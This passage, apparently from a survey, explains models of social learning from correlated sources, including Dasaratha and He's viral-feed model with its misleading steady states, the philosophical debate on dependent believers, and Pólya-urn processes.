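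Suppose Ana posts first. Ben and Carla each read Ana's post, add their own signal and post their conclusions, and Dev reads Ben and Carla. If Dev can also see Ana's post, he adds up Ben's and Carla's evidence, subtracts Ana's once and adds his own. This gives all four signals their correct weight of 1. If he can't see Ana's post, he must count Ana's signal too heavily, Ben's and Carla's too lightly, or both. The best compromise is to give Ben's and Carla's conclusions a weight of 2/3 each, which gives Ana's signal a weight of 4/3 and Ben's and Carla's own signals 2/3 each.

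Dasaratha and He show that a rational person's belief in any such network is exactly as accurate as a belief based on some number of independent signals, which need not be a whole number. For Dev, that number is four if he sees Ana's post and 11/3 if he does not.

That loss is small, but it grows quickly as more people read Ana. If a hundred people read her and Dev reads all of them, his belief is worth 4.96 signals, compared with 101 if none of them had read her. Even with a million people, it would stay below five. Each person's belief combines their own signal with Ana's, so the correlation between any two beliefs is 0.5. Under the formula for the effective number of reports, any number of such beliefs counts as at most two independent ones, or four signals, and Dev's own signal makes five.

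In the larger model, people arrive in generations of K, and each person sees some or all of the previous generation but nobody earlier. Aggregative efficiency is the fraction of all private signals that people's actions incorporate in the long run. If everyone sees the whole previous generation, it equals

(2K − 1)/K².

A line of single individuals (K = 1) uses every signal. In the long run, each generation of ten adds the equivalent of 1.9 signals, or 19 percent of what it receives, and each generation of a hundred adds 1.99, or 2 percent. The long-run figure stays below two signals per generation, whatever the generation size. Early generations add little more, since each one from the third on adds at most three.

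Showing people only part of the previous generation doesn't help in the networks that Dasaratha and He study, where everyone sees the same number of people, d, and any two members of a generation have the same number of these, s, in common. The signals added per generation are

1 + (d² − d)/(d² − d + s),

which rises with d and falls with s. For a given K, however, these symmetric networks tie s to d so tightly that the two effects cancel, and every network with d of at least two adds 2 − 1/K signals. Even people who read almost entirely different predecessors end up with highly correlated beliefs, because a few generations back they have the same ancestors.

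The crowd still learns the state eventually in all of these networks, and it may learn faster in asymmetric ones, though Dasaratha and He leave open how much faster. They also find a simple remedy for when everyone sees the whole previous generation. If each person could also see the private signal of one member of that generation, they could work out the shared component and subtract it. This would raise efficiency from nearly zero to one in large generations. On a platform, at least one user would have to post their own evidence next to their conclusion.

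### Separating a source's error from the truth

A reader who never sees the common source can sometimes work out its error from the differences between those who used it. *Social Learning in a Dynamic Environment* (Dasaratha, Golub and Hak, 2019) illustrates this with a source whose report many media outlets can see. The state here is a number, such as how many phones in every thousand overheat. Each outlet also has an independent signal and publishes a weighted average of the two, with weight w on its own signal and 1 − w on the source's report. The public sees only what the outlets publish.

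If all outlets are equally precise, a reader does best by averaging them. The outlets' own errors cancel out, but a share 1 − w of the source's error remains no matter how many outlets the reader follows. If the outlets are as precise as the source, w is one half, so half of the source's error remains and the average is as accurate as four independent signals. Dev faced the same limit before he added his own signal.

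Now suppose the outlets fall into two groups. The better-informed outlets put a weight of 0.75 on their own signals and 0.25 on the source's report, while the others put 0.5 on each. The true figure is 10 phones per thousand, but the source reported 14, so the better-informed outlets publish 11 on average and the others 12. A reader who knows the weights can see that reducing the source's share from 0.5 to 0.25 lowered the average estimate by one, so reducing it to zero would lower it by one more, to 10. The reader can calculate this by doubling the better-informed outlets' average and subtracting the other group's (2 × 11 − 12).

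If the less accurate outlets improved until they matched the others, every outlet would publish about 11 and the reader could no longer find the source's error. Dasaratha and colleagues find the same effect in their main model, where the state drifts over time and people see their neighbors' recent estimates. In that model, giving everyone better signals can make the community learn much less if it also makes the signals alike. Diverse signals help only people who understand the correlations well enough to subtract some neighbors' estimates, and people who use the simple averaging rules examined in the paper do not get this benefit. Subtracting also magnifies noise, so a reader with only a handful of outlets in each group would gain less than the example suggests.

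Readers can also learn a source's bias by observing it over time. In Liang and Mu (2018), *Complementary Information and Learning Traps*, people arrive one by one, each picks one source to consult, and everyone sees what it reported. The sources may share unknown biases. Suppose there is a weak but unbiased source, a precise outlet with an unknown slant, and an archive that reveals the slant but nothing about the question at hand. If the slant could be large, someone who consults only the outlet learns little. Each person therefore does best to pick the weak source, and the community never discovers that the outlet and the archive together are better.

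Liang and Mu call this a learning trap. They prove that a community always ends up using the best sources if it can't learn the state from fewer sources than there are unknowns, counting the state and each bias as one unknown. In that case, people have to learn the biases to learn the state. If a smaller set of sources is enough to learn the state, people can get trapped using it, depending on their initial beliefs. They still learn the state in the long run, but may do so far more slowly than they could.

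### When nobody knows the correlation

Users of a platform seldom know how its sources are related. *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin, 2021) studies a reader who knows how accurate each source is but nothing about the correlations between them. The paper looks for the strategy with the highest expected payoff under the least favorable correlation. With two states and two possible actions, that strategy is to follow the single best source and ignore the others.

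This is easy to accept when one source is better than the rest. Suppose one source has a precision of 0.70 and fifty others have 0.69. Each of the fifty might be a copy of the best source that reverses its verdict at random one time in forty. If so, they add no information, and a reader who can't rule this out isn't guaranteed a precision above 0.70.

The result also holds when each source is better than the other in some respect. In one example, patients are equally likely to have Covid or flu, and a treatment is worth 30 to a Covid patient and −20 to a flu patient. A cough occurs in 90 percent of Covid patients and 50 percent of flu patients, and a fever in 50 percent and 90 percent. Nobody has studied the two symptoms together, so their correlation is unknown. Treating everyone who coughs is worth 8.5 per patient and treating everyone without a fever is worth 6.5, whatever the correlation.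 Treating everyone except patients with a fever and no cough would be worth 8.75 if the symptoms were independent given the disease, but only 7.5 under the least favorable correlation. Compared with using the cough alone, using both symptoms would therefore gain 0.25 under independence but could lose 1.

The general argument compares treatment rules by two rates, the share of Covid patients treated and the share of flu patients treated. Under the least favorable correlation between the symptoms, a doctor who sees both can achieve only weighted averages of the pairs of rates achievable using each symptom alone. The doctor's payoff is linear in the two rates, so no such average gives a higher payoff than the best rule that uses one symptom.

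With more than two actions, a reader may do best to use several sources, each for the comparison where it is most informative. If there is also a flu treatment with the payoffs reversed, and patients can receive both treatments, the doctor should use the cough to decide on the Covid treatment and the fever to decide on the flu treatment. This guarantees a payoff of 17, compared with 15 for either symptom alone. With two states, a reader never needs more sources than the number of actions minus one.

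Such caution can greatly reduce accuracy. Suppose a user must decide whether to share a claim and has 101 sources, each right 60 percent of the time. De Oliveira and colleagues cite a result by Arieli and coauthors that following one source at random is optimal when the sources are symmetric, so the user can guarantee only 60 percent accuracy. If the sources were in fact independent, a majority vote would be right 98 percent of the time. Ignoring all but one source therefore makes sense only for someone who knows nothing about the correlation. A user who knew only that the sources formed five independent groups of roughly equal size could already reach 68 percent.

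### Whether agreement among dependent believers is evidence

Philosophers have debated the similar question of whether a layperson should side with the majority when experts disagree. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, argued that numbers alone do not justify this. If a guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, they are exactly as reliable as the guru, but their agreement still adds no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion.

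Goldman's argument uses likelihood ratios. Once a listener knows that X believes a claim, the news that Y also believes it multiplies the odds on the claim by

P(Y believes it, given that X does and it is true) / P(Y believes it, given that X does and it is false).

Y's agreement with X raises the odds that X is right only if Y would have been less likely to agree had X been wrong. This may be because Y has separate evidence, as a second eyewitness does, or because Y examined X's reasons and could have found a flaw. Agreement from a blind follower leaves the odds unchanged, as a copied report does. So does agreement from someone who goes along with X 80 percent of the time, whether or not X is right.

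Coady objects in *When experts disagree* that the principle behind this argument is not true in general and that Goldman's formal proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. Jennifer Lackey went further in 2013 and rejected the widely held view that completely dependent beliefs carry no weight of their own. Partial dependence is not a good reason to ignore someone. In *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, a Portuguese-language overview of the dispute, Alves and Posselt give the example of two experts who rely on the same new book. Their agreement is stronger evidence than one expert's opinion because each uses their own expertise to assess the book.

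Lackey argued that no special principle about dependence is needed when one person's belief depends completely on another's. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* explains the argument with a logic exam in which Chad copies Beth's answer. If Chad first checked the answer or considered whether Beth is reliable, his agreement is some evidence that she is right. If he copied blindly, he was irrational and therefore not Beth's equal as a thinker, which is reason enough to disregard him.

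Barnett's reply is a case in which everyone is rational and nobody copies. Millions of people determine the sex of chickens with one method, and Dawn uses another. Both methods are right 90 percent of the time, and nobody misapplies them. The millions say a certain chicken is male, and Dawn says it is female. An onlooker should consider the two answers equally likely, because the millions were bound to agree with each other. Barnett concludes that beliefs are dependent when one can be predicted from the other, even if the believers have had no causal contact. A second person's belief adds no evidence if someone who knew the first person's belief could have been certain of the second in advance.

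This account also shows how much evidence Chad's checking adds. Suppose Beth is right five times in six. If Chad copies her blindly, the probability that she is right stays at 0.83. If he is independent and equally reliable, his agreement raises it to 0.96. If he copies her answer but catches half of her mistakes, his agreement raises it to 0.91. Lackey is right that a critical copier provides evidence, but such a copier also passes Goldman's test, since Chad would have been less likely to agree if Beth had been wrong. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what counts as "dependent". How strongly repetition supports a story in a feed depends on how often the people who repeated it would have declined to do so if it had been false.

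### Correlation that reveals the state

Barnett also describes two contrarians who are each right five times in six but never wrong at the same time. When they agree, they are certainly right, so their agreement is stronger evidence than that of two independent people. A remark in Brandl (2025), *The Social Learning Barrier*, gives an extreme case. Three people have signals of precision 2/3, correlated so that exactly two of the three are right each time. If each person acts on their own signal and sees what the others do, everyone knows the state after one round. A majority of three independent people with the same precision would be wrong 26 percent of the time. The correlation between any two signals in Brandl's example is −0.5, which makes the denominator zero in the formula for the effective number of reports, so the number is infinite.

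Correlation this extreme is a special case. Brandl's main result concerns people who receive new signals every period and repeatedly see each other's actions. If no combination of signals rules out a state and the signals are independent from one period to the next, at least one person learns at or below a speed limit set by how informative each person's own signals are. Neither the size of the community nor the correlation between its members' signals can raise that limit. With signals of precision 0.75, someone who could see four people's independent signals would learn faster than the slowest learner in a network of any size.

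Positive correlation can also reveal the state if the reader knows its structure. Consider again a very large crowd with q = 0.6 and an opinion leader, whom each person now copies with probability 0.2. If the state is A, the share of people who choose A is 68 percent when the leader is right and 48 percent when the leader is wrong. If the state is B, the corresponding shares are 32 and 52 percent. All four shares are different, so a reader who knows q and the copying probability can infer the state from the exact share, even though the majority is wrong whenever the leader is. For example, if 48 percent choose A, the reader can infer that A is true. But a small error about the copying probability can reverse the conclusion. If people actually copied the leader with probability 0.1, a mistaken leader would leave 54 percent of the crowd choosing A when A is true, and a reader who took this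 for a noisy 52 percent would conclude that the state is B.

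## Theory: a feed in which each user endorses several signals

A feed can correlate users' endorsements even if each user has a separate source. *Learning from Viral Content* (Dasaratha and He, 2022; still under revision in 2026) models such a feed. Users' private signals are conditionally independent in the model. Correlation enters when each user endorses several signals together, and again when the platform shows the endorsed signals to later users, whose beliefs then have a common origin.

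Everyone in the model is rational and wants to endorse true signals. Even so, false signals can permanently dominate the feed if the platform gives enough weight to popularity. Below that level, giving weight to popularity makes the feed more accurate.

### One user's turn

The state is A or B with equal probability, and users arrive one at a time. Each turn has four steps:

1. The user receives a private signal of precision q.
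2. The platform shows the user K earlier signals, filling each slot separately. With probability λ, it picks a signal in proportion to popularity, so a signal with six points is three times as likely to appear as one with two. Otherwise, it picks uniformly at random from all earlier signals.
3. The user endorses C of the K signals, and each gains a popularity point. The user earns a fixed reward for every endorsed signal that matches the state.
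4. The user posts their own signal, which starts with one point.

Each turn therefore adds C + 1 points. The first K users see no feed and only post. In the main version, C is at most half of K, so the majority side of a feed always has enough signals to use up a user's capacity.

Users know q, K, C, λ and how others behave, and they reason by Bayes' rule. They don't know the state, their position in the sequence, or how popular or old the signals in their feed are. It is realistic that users don't know their positions, and this assumption lets them all use the same strategy. If they knew their positions, their behavior would change as the feed changed, and Dasaratha and He say it is unclear whether the process would converge.

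One of their examples has a precision of 0.55, seven signals in the feed and three endorsements per user. Under the majority rule, a user who sees four signals for A and three for B endorses three of those for A, whatever their own signal. (Private signals break ties, but a feed of seven has none.)

### Where the feed settles

Viral accuracy, x, is the share of all popularity points held by signals that match the state. It determines how good the next user's feed will be. Any given slot holds a true signal with probability

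y = λx + (1 − λ)q,

which Dasaratha and He call the sampling accuracy.

The next user then adds C + 1 new points, and the inflow accuracy function, φ(x), is the share of these that goes to true signals on average. Under the majority rule with an odd K, it is

φ(x) = (q + C·M(y)) / (1 + C),

where M(y) is the probability that most of the K signals in the feed are true. The q in the numerator comes from the user's own post and the rest from the endorsements.

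In the example with λ = 1, the platform fills every slot by popularity. If true signals hold 60 percent of the points, the majority of a feed is true with probability 0.71, and true signals receive 67 percent of the new points, so viral accuracy tends to rise. If they hold 30 percent, the majority is true with probability 0.13, and true signals receive 23 percent of the new points, so viral accuracy tends to fall. The threshold between falling and rising is 0.480, where the true share of new points equals the current share but any small departure grows. The two shares are also equal at 0.146 and 0.884, where small departures shrink.

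In the long run, viral accuracy can settle only at a fixed point, a level x where φ(x) = x. After t users, the next user changes viral accuracy by the difference between the new points' accuracy and x, divided by t + 1. For example, a thousand users have created about 4,000 points, so the next four can change viral accuracy by at most a tenth of a percentage point. These steps shrink slowly enough that the average drift can always move viral accuracy to a fixed point, but fast enough that the noise dies out. Viral accuracy therefore converges with probability one to one of finitely many possible levels.

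Which of the two outcomes occurs depends on luck in the early posts. At a precision of 0.55, there is a 39 percent chance that most of the first seven posts are false. Later posts may still correct this, but each has less influence than the one before.

Theorem 1 in the paper states which fixed points are possible outcomes, or steady states. Viral accuracy converges with positive probability to every fixed point that is stable from at least one side, and it never converges to anything that is not a fixed point. It can therefore converge even to a point that is stable from one side only, where the curve of φ touches the diagonal without crossing it. This is surprising because one might expect random noise to eventually push the process over to the unstable side.

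Noise need not carry viral accuracy past the fixed point, because the noise fades faster than the distance to that point. When viral accuracy approaches from below, on the stable side, the drift weakens as the gap narrows, so the gap closes very slowly. In the example, by a rough calculation, the gap is still about five percentage points after a million users, while all the remaining noise typically adds up to less than a tenth of a percentage point. Pemantle (1991), in *When are touchpoints limits for generalized Pólya urns?*, studied the same question for a simpler process, an urn to which someone keeps adding red or black balls with probabilities that depend on the current mix. His answer depends on the shape of the curve near the fixed point. Dasaratha and He extend his method to a feed that gains C + 1 points at a time and in which the share of true posts also fluctuates.

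### When false signals can take over

A steady state is informative if most of the signals that the platform samples for its feeds are true and misleading if most are false. The following values for the example assume that everyone uses the majority rule:

| Virality weight λ | Steady state | Viral accuracy | Share of feed signals that are true | Chance that a feed's majority is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
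| 0 | informative | 0.594 | 0.550 | 0.608 |
| 0.3 | informative | 0.632 | 0.575 | 0.660 |
| 0.6 | informative | 0.782 | 0.689 | 0.860 |
| 0.76 | informative | 0.853 | 0.780 | 0.954 |
| 0.76 | misleading | 0.309 | 0.367 | 0.228 |
| 0.9 | informative | 0.877 | 0.844 | 0.986 |
| 0.9 | misleading | 0.163 | 0.202 | 0.035 |
| 1 | informative | 0.884 | 0.884 | 0.995 |
| 1 | misleading | 0.146 | 0.146 | 0.011 |

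When λ is below about 0.76, there is a single steady state, which becomes more accurate as λ rises. Dasaratha and He prove this in general as Proposition 3. If the seven signals in a feed are chosen at random, they are independent, and their majority is right 61 percent of the time. A popular signal carries more information because earlier users endorsed it after each seeing seven signals, and still earlier endorsements had influenced which signals they saw. When true signals are more popular than their numbers would make them, more weight on popularity puts more of them into feeds, which leads users to endorse more of them. Just below the threshold, the majority of a feed is right 95 percent of the time.

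A misleading steady state appears when the virality weight λ reaches about 0.76. This threshold is the critical virality weight, λ*, which Dasaratha and He define as the smallest λ at which the majority rule has a fixed point at or below one half. At λ*, the curve of φ just touches the diagonal at a viral accuracy of 0.31, so we need the result about one-sided stability to be sure that a community ever ends up there.

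Theorem 2 extends this from the majority rule to rational behavior. Dasaratha and He study equilibria, in which each user's strategy is the best reply to everyone else's, as the number of users grows. For positive λ up to and including λ*, the majority rule is the only equilibrium that remains in the limit. Below λ*, the majority rule leads to a single steady state, where viral accuracy is higher than q. At λ* and above, every equilibrium that remains in the limit has at least one misleading steady state.

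The proof needs two facts. First, the majority rule is the strategy most prone to misleading steady states. When most signals in the feed are false, a user who sometimes sides with their own signal against the majority endorses more true signals than one who never does, because private signals are more likely to be true than false. So if any plausible strategy can sustain a misleading steady state, the majority rule can too. Second, the majority rule is the best reply whenever there is no misleading steady state and the population is large. Signals in the feed are then more accurate than q, so even a lead of four to three outweighs a contrary private signal.

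When λ is above λ*, every equilibrium has a misleading steady state. If one did not, everyone would use the majority rule by the second fact, but the majority rule has a misleading steady state at that λ. When λ is below λ*, no equilibrium has a misleading steady state. If one did, the majority rule would have one too, which contradicts the definition of λ*. Everyone therefore uses the majority rule.

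This makes an otherwise very hard problem manageable, because checking whether a misleading steady state exists only requires solving a polynomial equation. Finding the equilibrium above λ* requires knowing how likely each steady state is, which depends on the platform's entire random history and has no formula.

Expected accuracy drops abruptly at λ*. The misleading steady state appears far away from the informative one, at 0.31 compared with 0.85 in the example, and communities reach it with positive probability as soon as it exists. If one in four did so, average viral accuracy would fall from 0.85 to 0.72 after an arbitrarily small change in λ. A platform that had gradually increased the weight on popularity and seen its feeds improve each time would have had no warning. (The paper also considers a weight that starts at zero and rises later, which can avoid the problem.)

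The threshold λ* depends on how good private signals are compared with what users see on the platform. With a feed of seven signals (K = 7) and three endorsements per user (C = 3), λ* is 0.76 for a precision of 0.55, 0.83 for 0.6, 0.93 for 0.7 and 0.99 for 0.8. At a precision of 0.85, there is no misleading steady state even if the platform ranks purely by popularity. Larger feeds lower the threshold. At a precision of 0.55 and with three endorsements, Dasaratha and He report 0.88 for a feed of six signals, 0.78 for eight and 0.72 for ten. Even sizes are comparable only with even sizes, and odd with odd, because users rely on their own signal when their feed is tied, which makes even-sized feeds safer. Having each user endorse more signals also lowers the threshold.

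### Why rational users don't escape

Users above the threshold know that their community may have reached a misleading steady state. They can't tell whether it has, because such a state when A is false looks much like an informative one when A is true.

In the example with λ = 1, suppose that a quarter of communities end up misled, which is close to the share in the paper's simulations of similar feeds. A user sees six signals for A and one for B. If every community were informative, the odds on A would be more than 25,000 to 1. With a quarter misled, they are about 2.9 to 1, close to the 3-to-1 odds that any given community is informative. Even a unanimous feed raises them only to 3.8 to 1. The user is right to be far less confident, but one private signal for B with a precision of 0.55 lowers the odds only from 2.9 to 1 to about 2.4 to 1, so the best choice is still to endorse signals for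 A.

In the quarter of communities that are misled, almost everyone follows the majority of their feed and is wrong. Across all communities, users who follow the majority of their feed are right 75 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for users who follow their own signal. Following one's own signal would give later users better feeds but make the user who does it less likely to be right, which is close to Banerjee's herd externality. A community could avoid misleading steady states if all its members agreed to rely more on their own signals, but each member would then have a good feed and an incentive to follow its majority instead.

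Above the threshold, users do adjust. In some of the equilibria that Dasaratha and He computed, users at least sometimes disregard a narrow majority and follow their own signal. The misleading steady state persists because feeds in that state seldom show a narrow majority.

The same reasoning limits what a platform can achieve by nudging people to trust their own information. Suppose that K is even and that a user earns u for endorsing a true signal and an extra v for endorsing one that agrees with their private signal. When the feed has two more signals for A than for B and the private signal points to B, the combined evidence favors A by at least one signal. The user then earns at least qu on average by endorsing A and at most (1 − q)u + v by endorsing B. If v is below (2q − 1)u, the nudge cannot change anyone's choice in an informative community, and above λ* the misleading steady state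 remains. This threshold for v is 0.1u at a precision of 0.55 and 0.4u at 0.7. A nudge of at least that size may work, but Dasaratha and He do not show that it will.

### How a misled feed differs from a cascade

At λ = 0, the feed is a random sample of private signals, and endorsements don't affect what anyone sees. This prevents the kind of error a cascade produces, but it also keeps information from accumulating, so the millionth user sees seven signals of precision 0.55, just as the eighth did.

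At λ = 1, the model is much closer to learning from actions. Sampling signals in proportion to popularity is the same as drawing popularity points at random, and each point records an earlier user's action. With C = 3, a quarter of the points come from posting a private signal and three quarters from endorsing. The feed therefore mostly reflects others' decisions, even though every item is a genuine signal. At the critical weight of 0.76, earlier endorsements determine about 57 percent of the slots.

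Acemoglu and colleagues found that when private beliefs are bounded, as they are here, people who learn from others' actions fail to learn the state on most networks. Imperfect learning is therefore unsurprising, but in the feed it also has a second cause, unrelated to herding. New posts keep arriving and some are false, so viral accuracy cannot settle above (q + C)/(1 + C), or 0.8875 in the example. Some new posts are also true, so it cannot settle below q/(1 + C), or 0.1375, and true signals never disappear.

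Dasaratha and He stress that in a misled feed, unlike in a classic cascade, new private information keeps arriving and remains visible. At λ = 1 in the example, 55 percent of all posts are true, and a user who could see the whole pool and count each post once would learn the state. But false posts average 7.6 points each and true posts 1.06, so 85 percent of what users see is false. Private signals can also still influence endorsements. If each feed shows six signals and one in five of all signals shown is true, 8 percent of feeds are tied, and users with tied feeds endorse the signals that agree with their own.

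A single published signal can break even a long cascade, but a feed's misleading steady state is stable, so viral accuracy drifts back to it after a small disturbance. If a million users in the example have settled at a viral accuracy of 0.146 with λ = 1, someone would have to add about 2.6 million points to true signals, on top of the four million points already in the system, to push it past 0.480 and start a recovery. Early on, a few dozen points would be enough, whether someone wanted to correct the community or mislead it. In a 2024 conference abstract of the paper, Dasaratha and He write that platforms showing more viral content may be very sensitive to malicious attackers, while those showing less are robust.

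### Capacity, motives and visible popularity

Every user in the model endorses exactly C signals. Dasaratha and He assume this mainly because it simplifies the analysis, but they also note that people endorse only a small part of what they read. Among the most active tenth of Twitter users, the median was 70 favorites a month. Users in the model wouldn't endorse fewer signals if they could, because there is no penalty for endorsing a false one.

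With such a penalty, unsure users might abstain, which would have two opposing effects. If only confident people endorse, endorsements in a misled community are more lopsided. When 40 percent of sampled signals are true, 71 percent of endorsements go to false signals under the majority rule, compared with 89 percent if people endorse only when at least six of the seven agree. But these selective users also endorse much less, so new posts, which are mostly true, count for more. The second effect is stronger in this example, where the threshold rises from 0.76 to about 0.92, but it may not be stronger in general. Dasaratha and He acknowledge that when the number of endorsements varies, a more selective strategy could plausibly have a misleading steady state even if the majority rule has none. Their test could then miss such a state.

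The assumption that users want to endorse the truth is more open to challenge. In its favor, Dasaratha and He cite experiments by Pennycook and colleagues in which people preferred to share news from more trustworthy sources. But they also cite work finding that false news spreads more widely than true news, possibly because it is more interesting. In *Social Attention and Information Transmission*, McAdams (2025) observes that people judge stories on humor and emotional resonance as well as accuracy. To explain why falsehoods persist, he adds such traits to a model of how stories spread.

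Dasaratha and He reply that their proof doesn't require users to care about truth. It works for any motive that makes the majority rule strictly the best choice when there is no misleading steady state, including a wish to share what is popular. Small departures from their assumptions about motives therefore don't matter, but a strong taste for amusing stories could. If false stories tend to be funnier, they would gain extra points at every level of viral accuracy, and misleading steady states would probably become more common. People who cared mainly about the community's long-run accuracy might do better than the model predicts, because they would consider how their endorsements affect later feeds.

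Real platforms usually show how many likes or shares a post has, but the model hides this. Dasaratha and He argue that it is hard to infer the truth from a post's popularity because so much else affects it, so seeing the counts might not help users discount popular signals and avoid the trap. They also analyze a version in which users have some of this information.

In that version, each user sees two feeds. The regular feed is a uniform random sample of everything people have posted. The viral feed comes from a separate pool. Whenever someone endorses a signal in the regular feed, the platform adds a copy to that pool with a fixed probability. Users know which feed is which and can weigh them differently. Every equilibrium still has a misleading steady state if the viral feed is large enough and the regular feed contains, at least half of the time, at least as many false signals as a user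 can endorse from it. With a precision of 0.55 and three endorsements, a regular feed of six signals is large enough to meet the second condition.

False signals prevail in this version because a large viral feed outweighs a small regular one. Users who see mostly false viral signals conclude that the false side is right and endorse the false signals in their regular feed, some of which then go viral too. The result covers only a model that sorts posts into viral and ordinary. A model with exact counts would have to track the popularity of every signal, which Dasaratha and He consider too complex to analyze. The theorem also doesn't specify how large the viral feed has to be.

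## Theory: endorsing signals in groups compared with one at a time

In Dasaratha and He's feed, a user who endorses three signals adds three popularity points based on a single viewing. Raising the number of endorsements per user, C, therefore makes endorsements arrive in larger correlated batches and also makes new posts a smaller share of all popularity points. Comparing the feed with a process in which popularity grows by one point at a time can show which of these effects lets false signals take over. Mathematicians have studied such processes for a century using models of urns to which colored balls are repeatedly added.

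### Urns that grow by one ball

The Pólya urn, which Eggenberger and Pólya introduced in 1923 as a simple model of contagion, starts with one white and one black ball. At each step someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same color. The share of white balls stays at one half on average across runs, but in each run it eventually settles near a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and one.

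The effect of adding balls to this urn in batches can be calculated exactly. *Generalized Pólya urns via stochastic approximation* (Renlund, 2010) gives the distribution of the final share of white balls when each draw adds several balls of the drawn color. It is a beta distribution whose two parameters are the initial numbers of white and black balls, each divided by the number of balls added per draw. If the urn starts with 12 white balls and 8 black ones, white ends up in the minority with probability 0.18 when each draw adds one ball, 0.25 when it adds two and 0.31 when it adds four. The average final share of white balls is 60 percent in every case. Adding four balls at a time to 12 and 8 is the same as adding one at a time to 3 and 2, so white's initial lead is less likely to last when the batches are larger.

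In 1980, Hill, Lane and Sudderth generalized the Pólya urn by letting the probability that the next ball is white be any function of the current white share. Franchini (2025), in *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth*, reviews the consequences of this urn function's shape. The white share depends on the urn function as viral accuracy in the feed depends on the inflow accuracy function. If the urn function is continuous, the white share converges with probability one to a fixed point. Hill, Lane and Sudderth's convergence result also covers some functions with jumps, according to *Large deviations for Generalized Polya Urns with arbitrary urn function* (2014).

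In one of Franchini's examples, each new customer asks three randomly chosen earlier customers which of two products they bought. The new customer buys the majority's product with probability p and the other one otherwise. If p is below 5/6, the market always ends up evenly split. Above 5/6, the even split is unstable and one product comes to dominate. At p = 0.9, the market shares end up at 85 and 15 percent, and chance in the early purchases determines which product gets the larger share.

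In another of his examples, each voter follows, with probability p, the majority of an odd-sized sample of earlier votes, and otherwise votes independently, choosing the first option with probability q. If p = C/(1 + C), the resulting urn function is identical to the inflow accuracy function of a feed that ranks purely by popularity (λ = 1) and whose users follow the majority rule. The two processes therefore have the same fixed points, even though the voters add one ball at a time and the users add C + 1.

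### Naive learners as an urn

The same urn describes people who learn from a tally of earlier choices, with each choice adding one ball. In *Sequential Naive Learning* (Arieli, Babichenko and Mueller-Frank, 2021), each person sees how many predecessors chose each of two actions, but not in what order, and has a conditionally independent private signal. People naively use the tally as their prior, so if 60 percent of predecessors chose A, they start with a 60 percent belief in A and then update it on their own signal by Bayes' rule.

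Suppose that the state is A, that signals have a precision of 0.7, that the tally starts with one choice for each state, and that people choose whichever state they consider more likely. If the first two people choose B, A's share of the tally falls to one quarter. Even someone who receives a signal for A then considers B more likely, so everybody chooses B from then on. The first two people both choose B with probability 0.09.

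If people instead choose A with a probability equal to their belief in A, which is called probability matching, the crowd always learns the state. For example, when A is true, the next person chooses A with probability 0.58 if half of the tally is for A, and with probability 0.29 if a fifth is. The urn function is above the share everywhere between zero and one, so the share of correct choices can only converge to one. This is because Bayesian updating leaves the average belief in A unchanged across the two states, but belief in A ends up higher on average when A is true. The average belief when A is true must therefore exceed the starting belief. Arieli and colleagues prove that probability matching is the only decision rule that lets these naive learners succeed for every informative kind of signal.

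Rational people do worse here when private beliefs are bounded, because they eventually stop using their own signals. People who probability match keep using theirs, but their own choices are less accurate as a result. Someone with an accurate belief of 0.8 would be right 80 percent of the time by choosing the more likely state, but only 68 percent of the time by matching. Learning is also very slow. If the tally follows its average path from an even start with q = 0.7, about one choice in ten is still wrong after a million people.

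Correlation neglect is a different kind of naivety, in which people treat every earlier choice as if it reflected only that person's own signal. Arieli and colleagues show that no decision rule then leads to learning, whatever the signals are like. People who neglect correlation react to the difference between the two counts, while the learners described above react to the proportion. With a tally of 520 to 480, those learners hold a belief of 0.52. At q = 0.7, people who neglect correlation calculate odds of more than a hundred trillion to one from the same tally, so a mistaken majority becomes almost impossible to reverse.

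If everyone in the probability-matching crowd added four balls instead of one, the share of correct choices would still converge to 1, because that is its only possible limit. Batches can affect the long-run outcome only if more than one limit is possible, as in the Pólya urn or in a feed with a misleading steady state.

### Urns that draw and add several balls

*Multiple drawing multi-colour urns by stochastic approximation* (Lasmar, Mailler and Selmi, 2018) studies urns in which someone draws several balls at each step and then adds balls according to the colors drawn. With two colors and a constant number of balls added per step, the white share again converges to a fixed point. If every share is a fixed point, as in Pólya's urn, the limit is random. The fixed points depend only on the expected additions, while the variance of the additions affects how far the share strays from a fixed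 point as it converges.

The feed at λ = 1 is nearly such an urn. If each popularity point is a ball, the platform draws K balls, and the user adds C balls of the majority color plus one ball for their own post. The only difference is that the color of this last ball is random.

Dasaratha and He list two differences between their model and the urns of Hill, Lane and Sudderth. Users endorse signals in correlated groups of C rather than one at a time, and both viral accuracy and the share of all posts that are true change over time. The share of true posts affects what users see only when the platform fills some slots at random, so it plays no role at λ = 1, where the feed is ranked purely by popularity. This makes λ = 1 a good case for studying group endorsement by itself.

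### Five signals, with one endorsement or two

The following comparison is a derivation from the definitions of Dasaratha and He's model, not a theorem from their paper. Let each feed contain five signals (K = 5), let private signals have a precision of 0.55 and set λ = 1. Users follow the majority rule. If true signals hold a share x of all popularity points, most of a feed is true with probability

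M(x) = 10x³ − 15x⁴ + 6x⁵,

which is the probability of at least three true signals out of five. The share of new points that goes to true signals is, on average,

φ(x) = (0.55 + C·M(x)) / (1 + C).

| Current share x | M(x) | φ(x) with one endorsement | φ(x) with two endorsements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.058 | 0.304 | 0.222 |
| 0.3 | 0.163 | 0.357 | 0.292 |
| 0.4 | 0.317 | 0.434 | 0.395 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.525 | 0.517 |
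| 0.6 | 0.683 | 0.616 | 0.638 |
| 0.7 | 0.837 | 0.693 | 0.741 |
| 0.8 | 0.942 | 0.746 | 0.811 |
| 0.9 | 0.991 | 0.771 | 0.844 |

With one endorsement per user, φ(x) is above x up to 0.6 and below it from 0.7. Setting φ(x) = x gives M(x) = 2x − 0.55, which holds at x = 0.679. This is the only solution because φ always rises more slowly than the diagonal, so it can cross it only once. The slope of M is 30x²(1 − x)², which peaks at 15/8 when x = 1/2, so the slope of φ never exceeds 15/16. False signals therefore cannot take over permanently, even though the platform ranks purely by popularity.

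With two endorsements, the slope of φ peaks at 5/4, which is steep enough for three crossings. The condition becomes M(x) = 1.5x − 0.275, and its solutions are 0.258, 0.428 and 0.822. Viral accuracy drifts away from 0.428, towards either a misleading steady state at 0.258, where only 11 percent of feeds have a true majority, or an informative one at 0.822.

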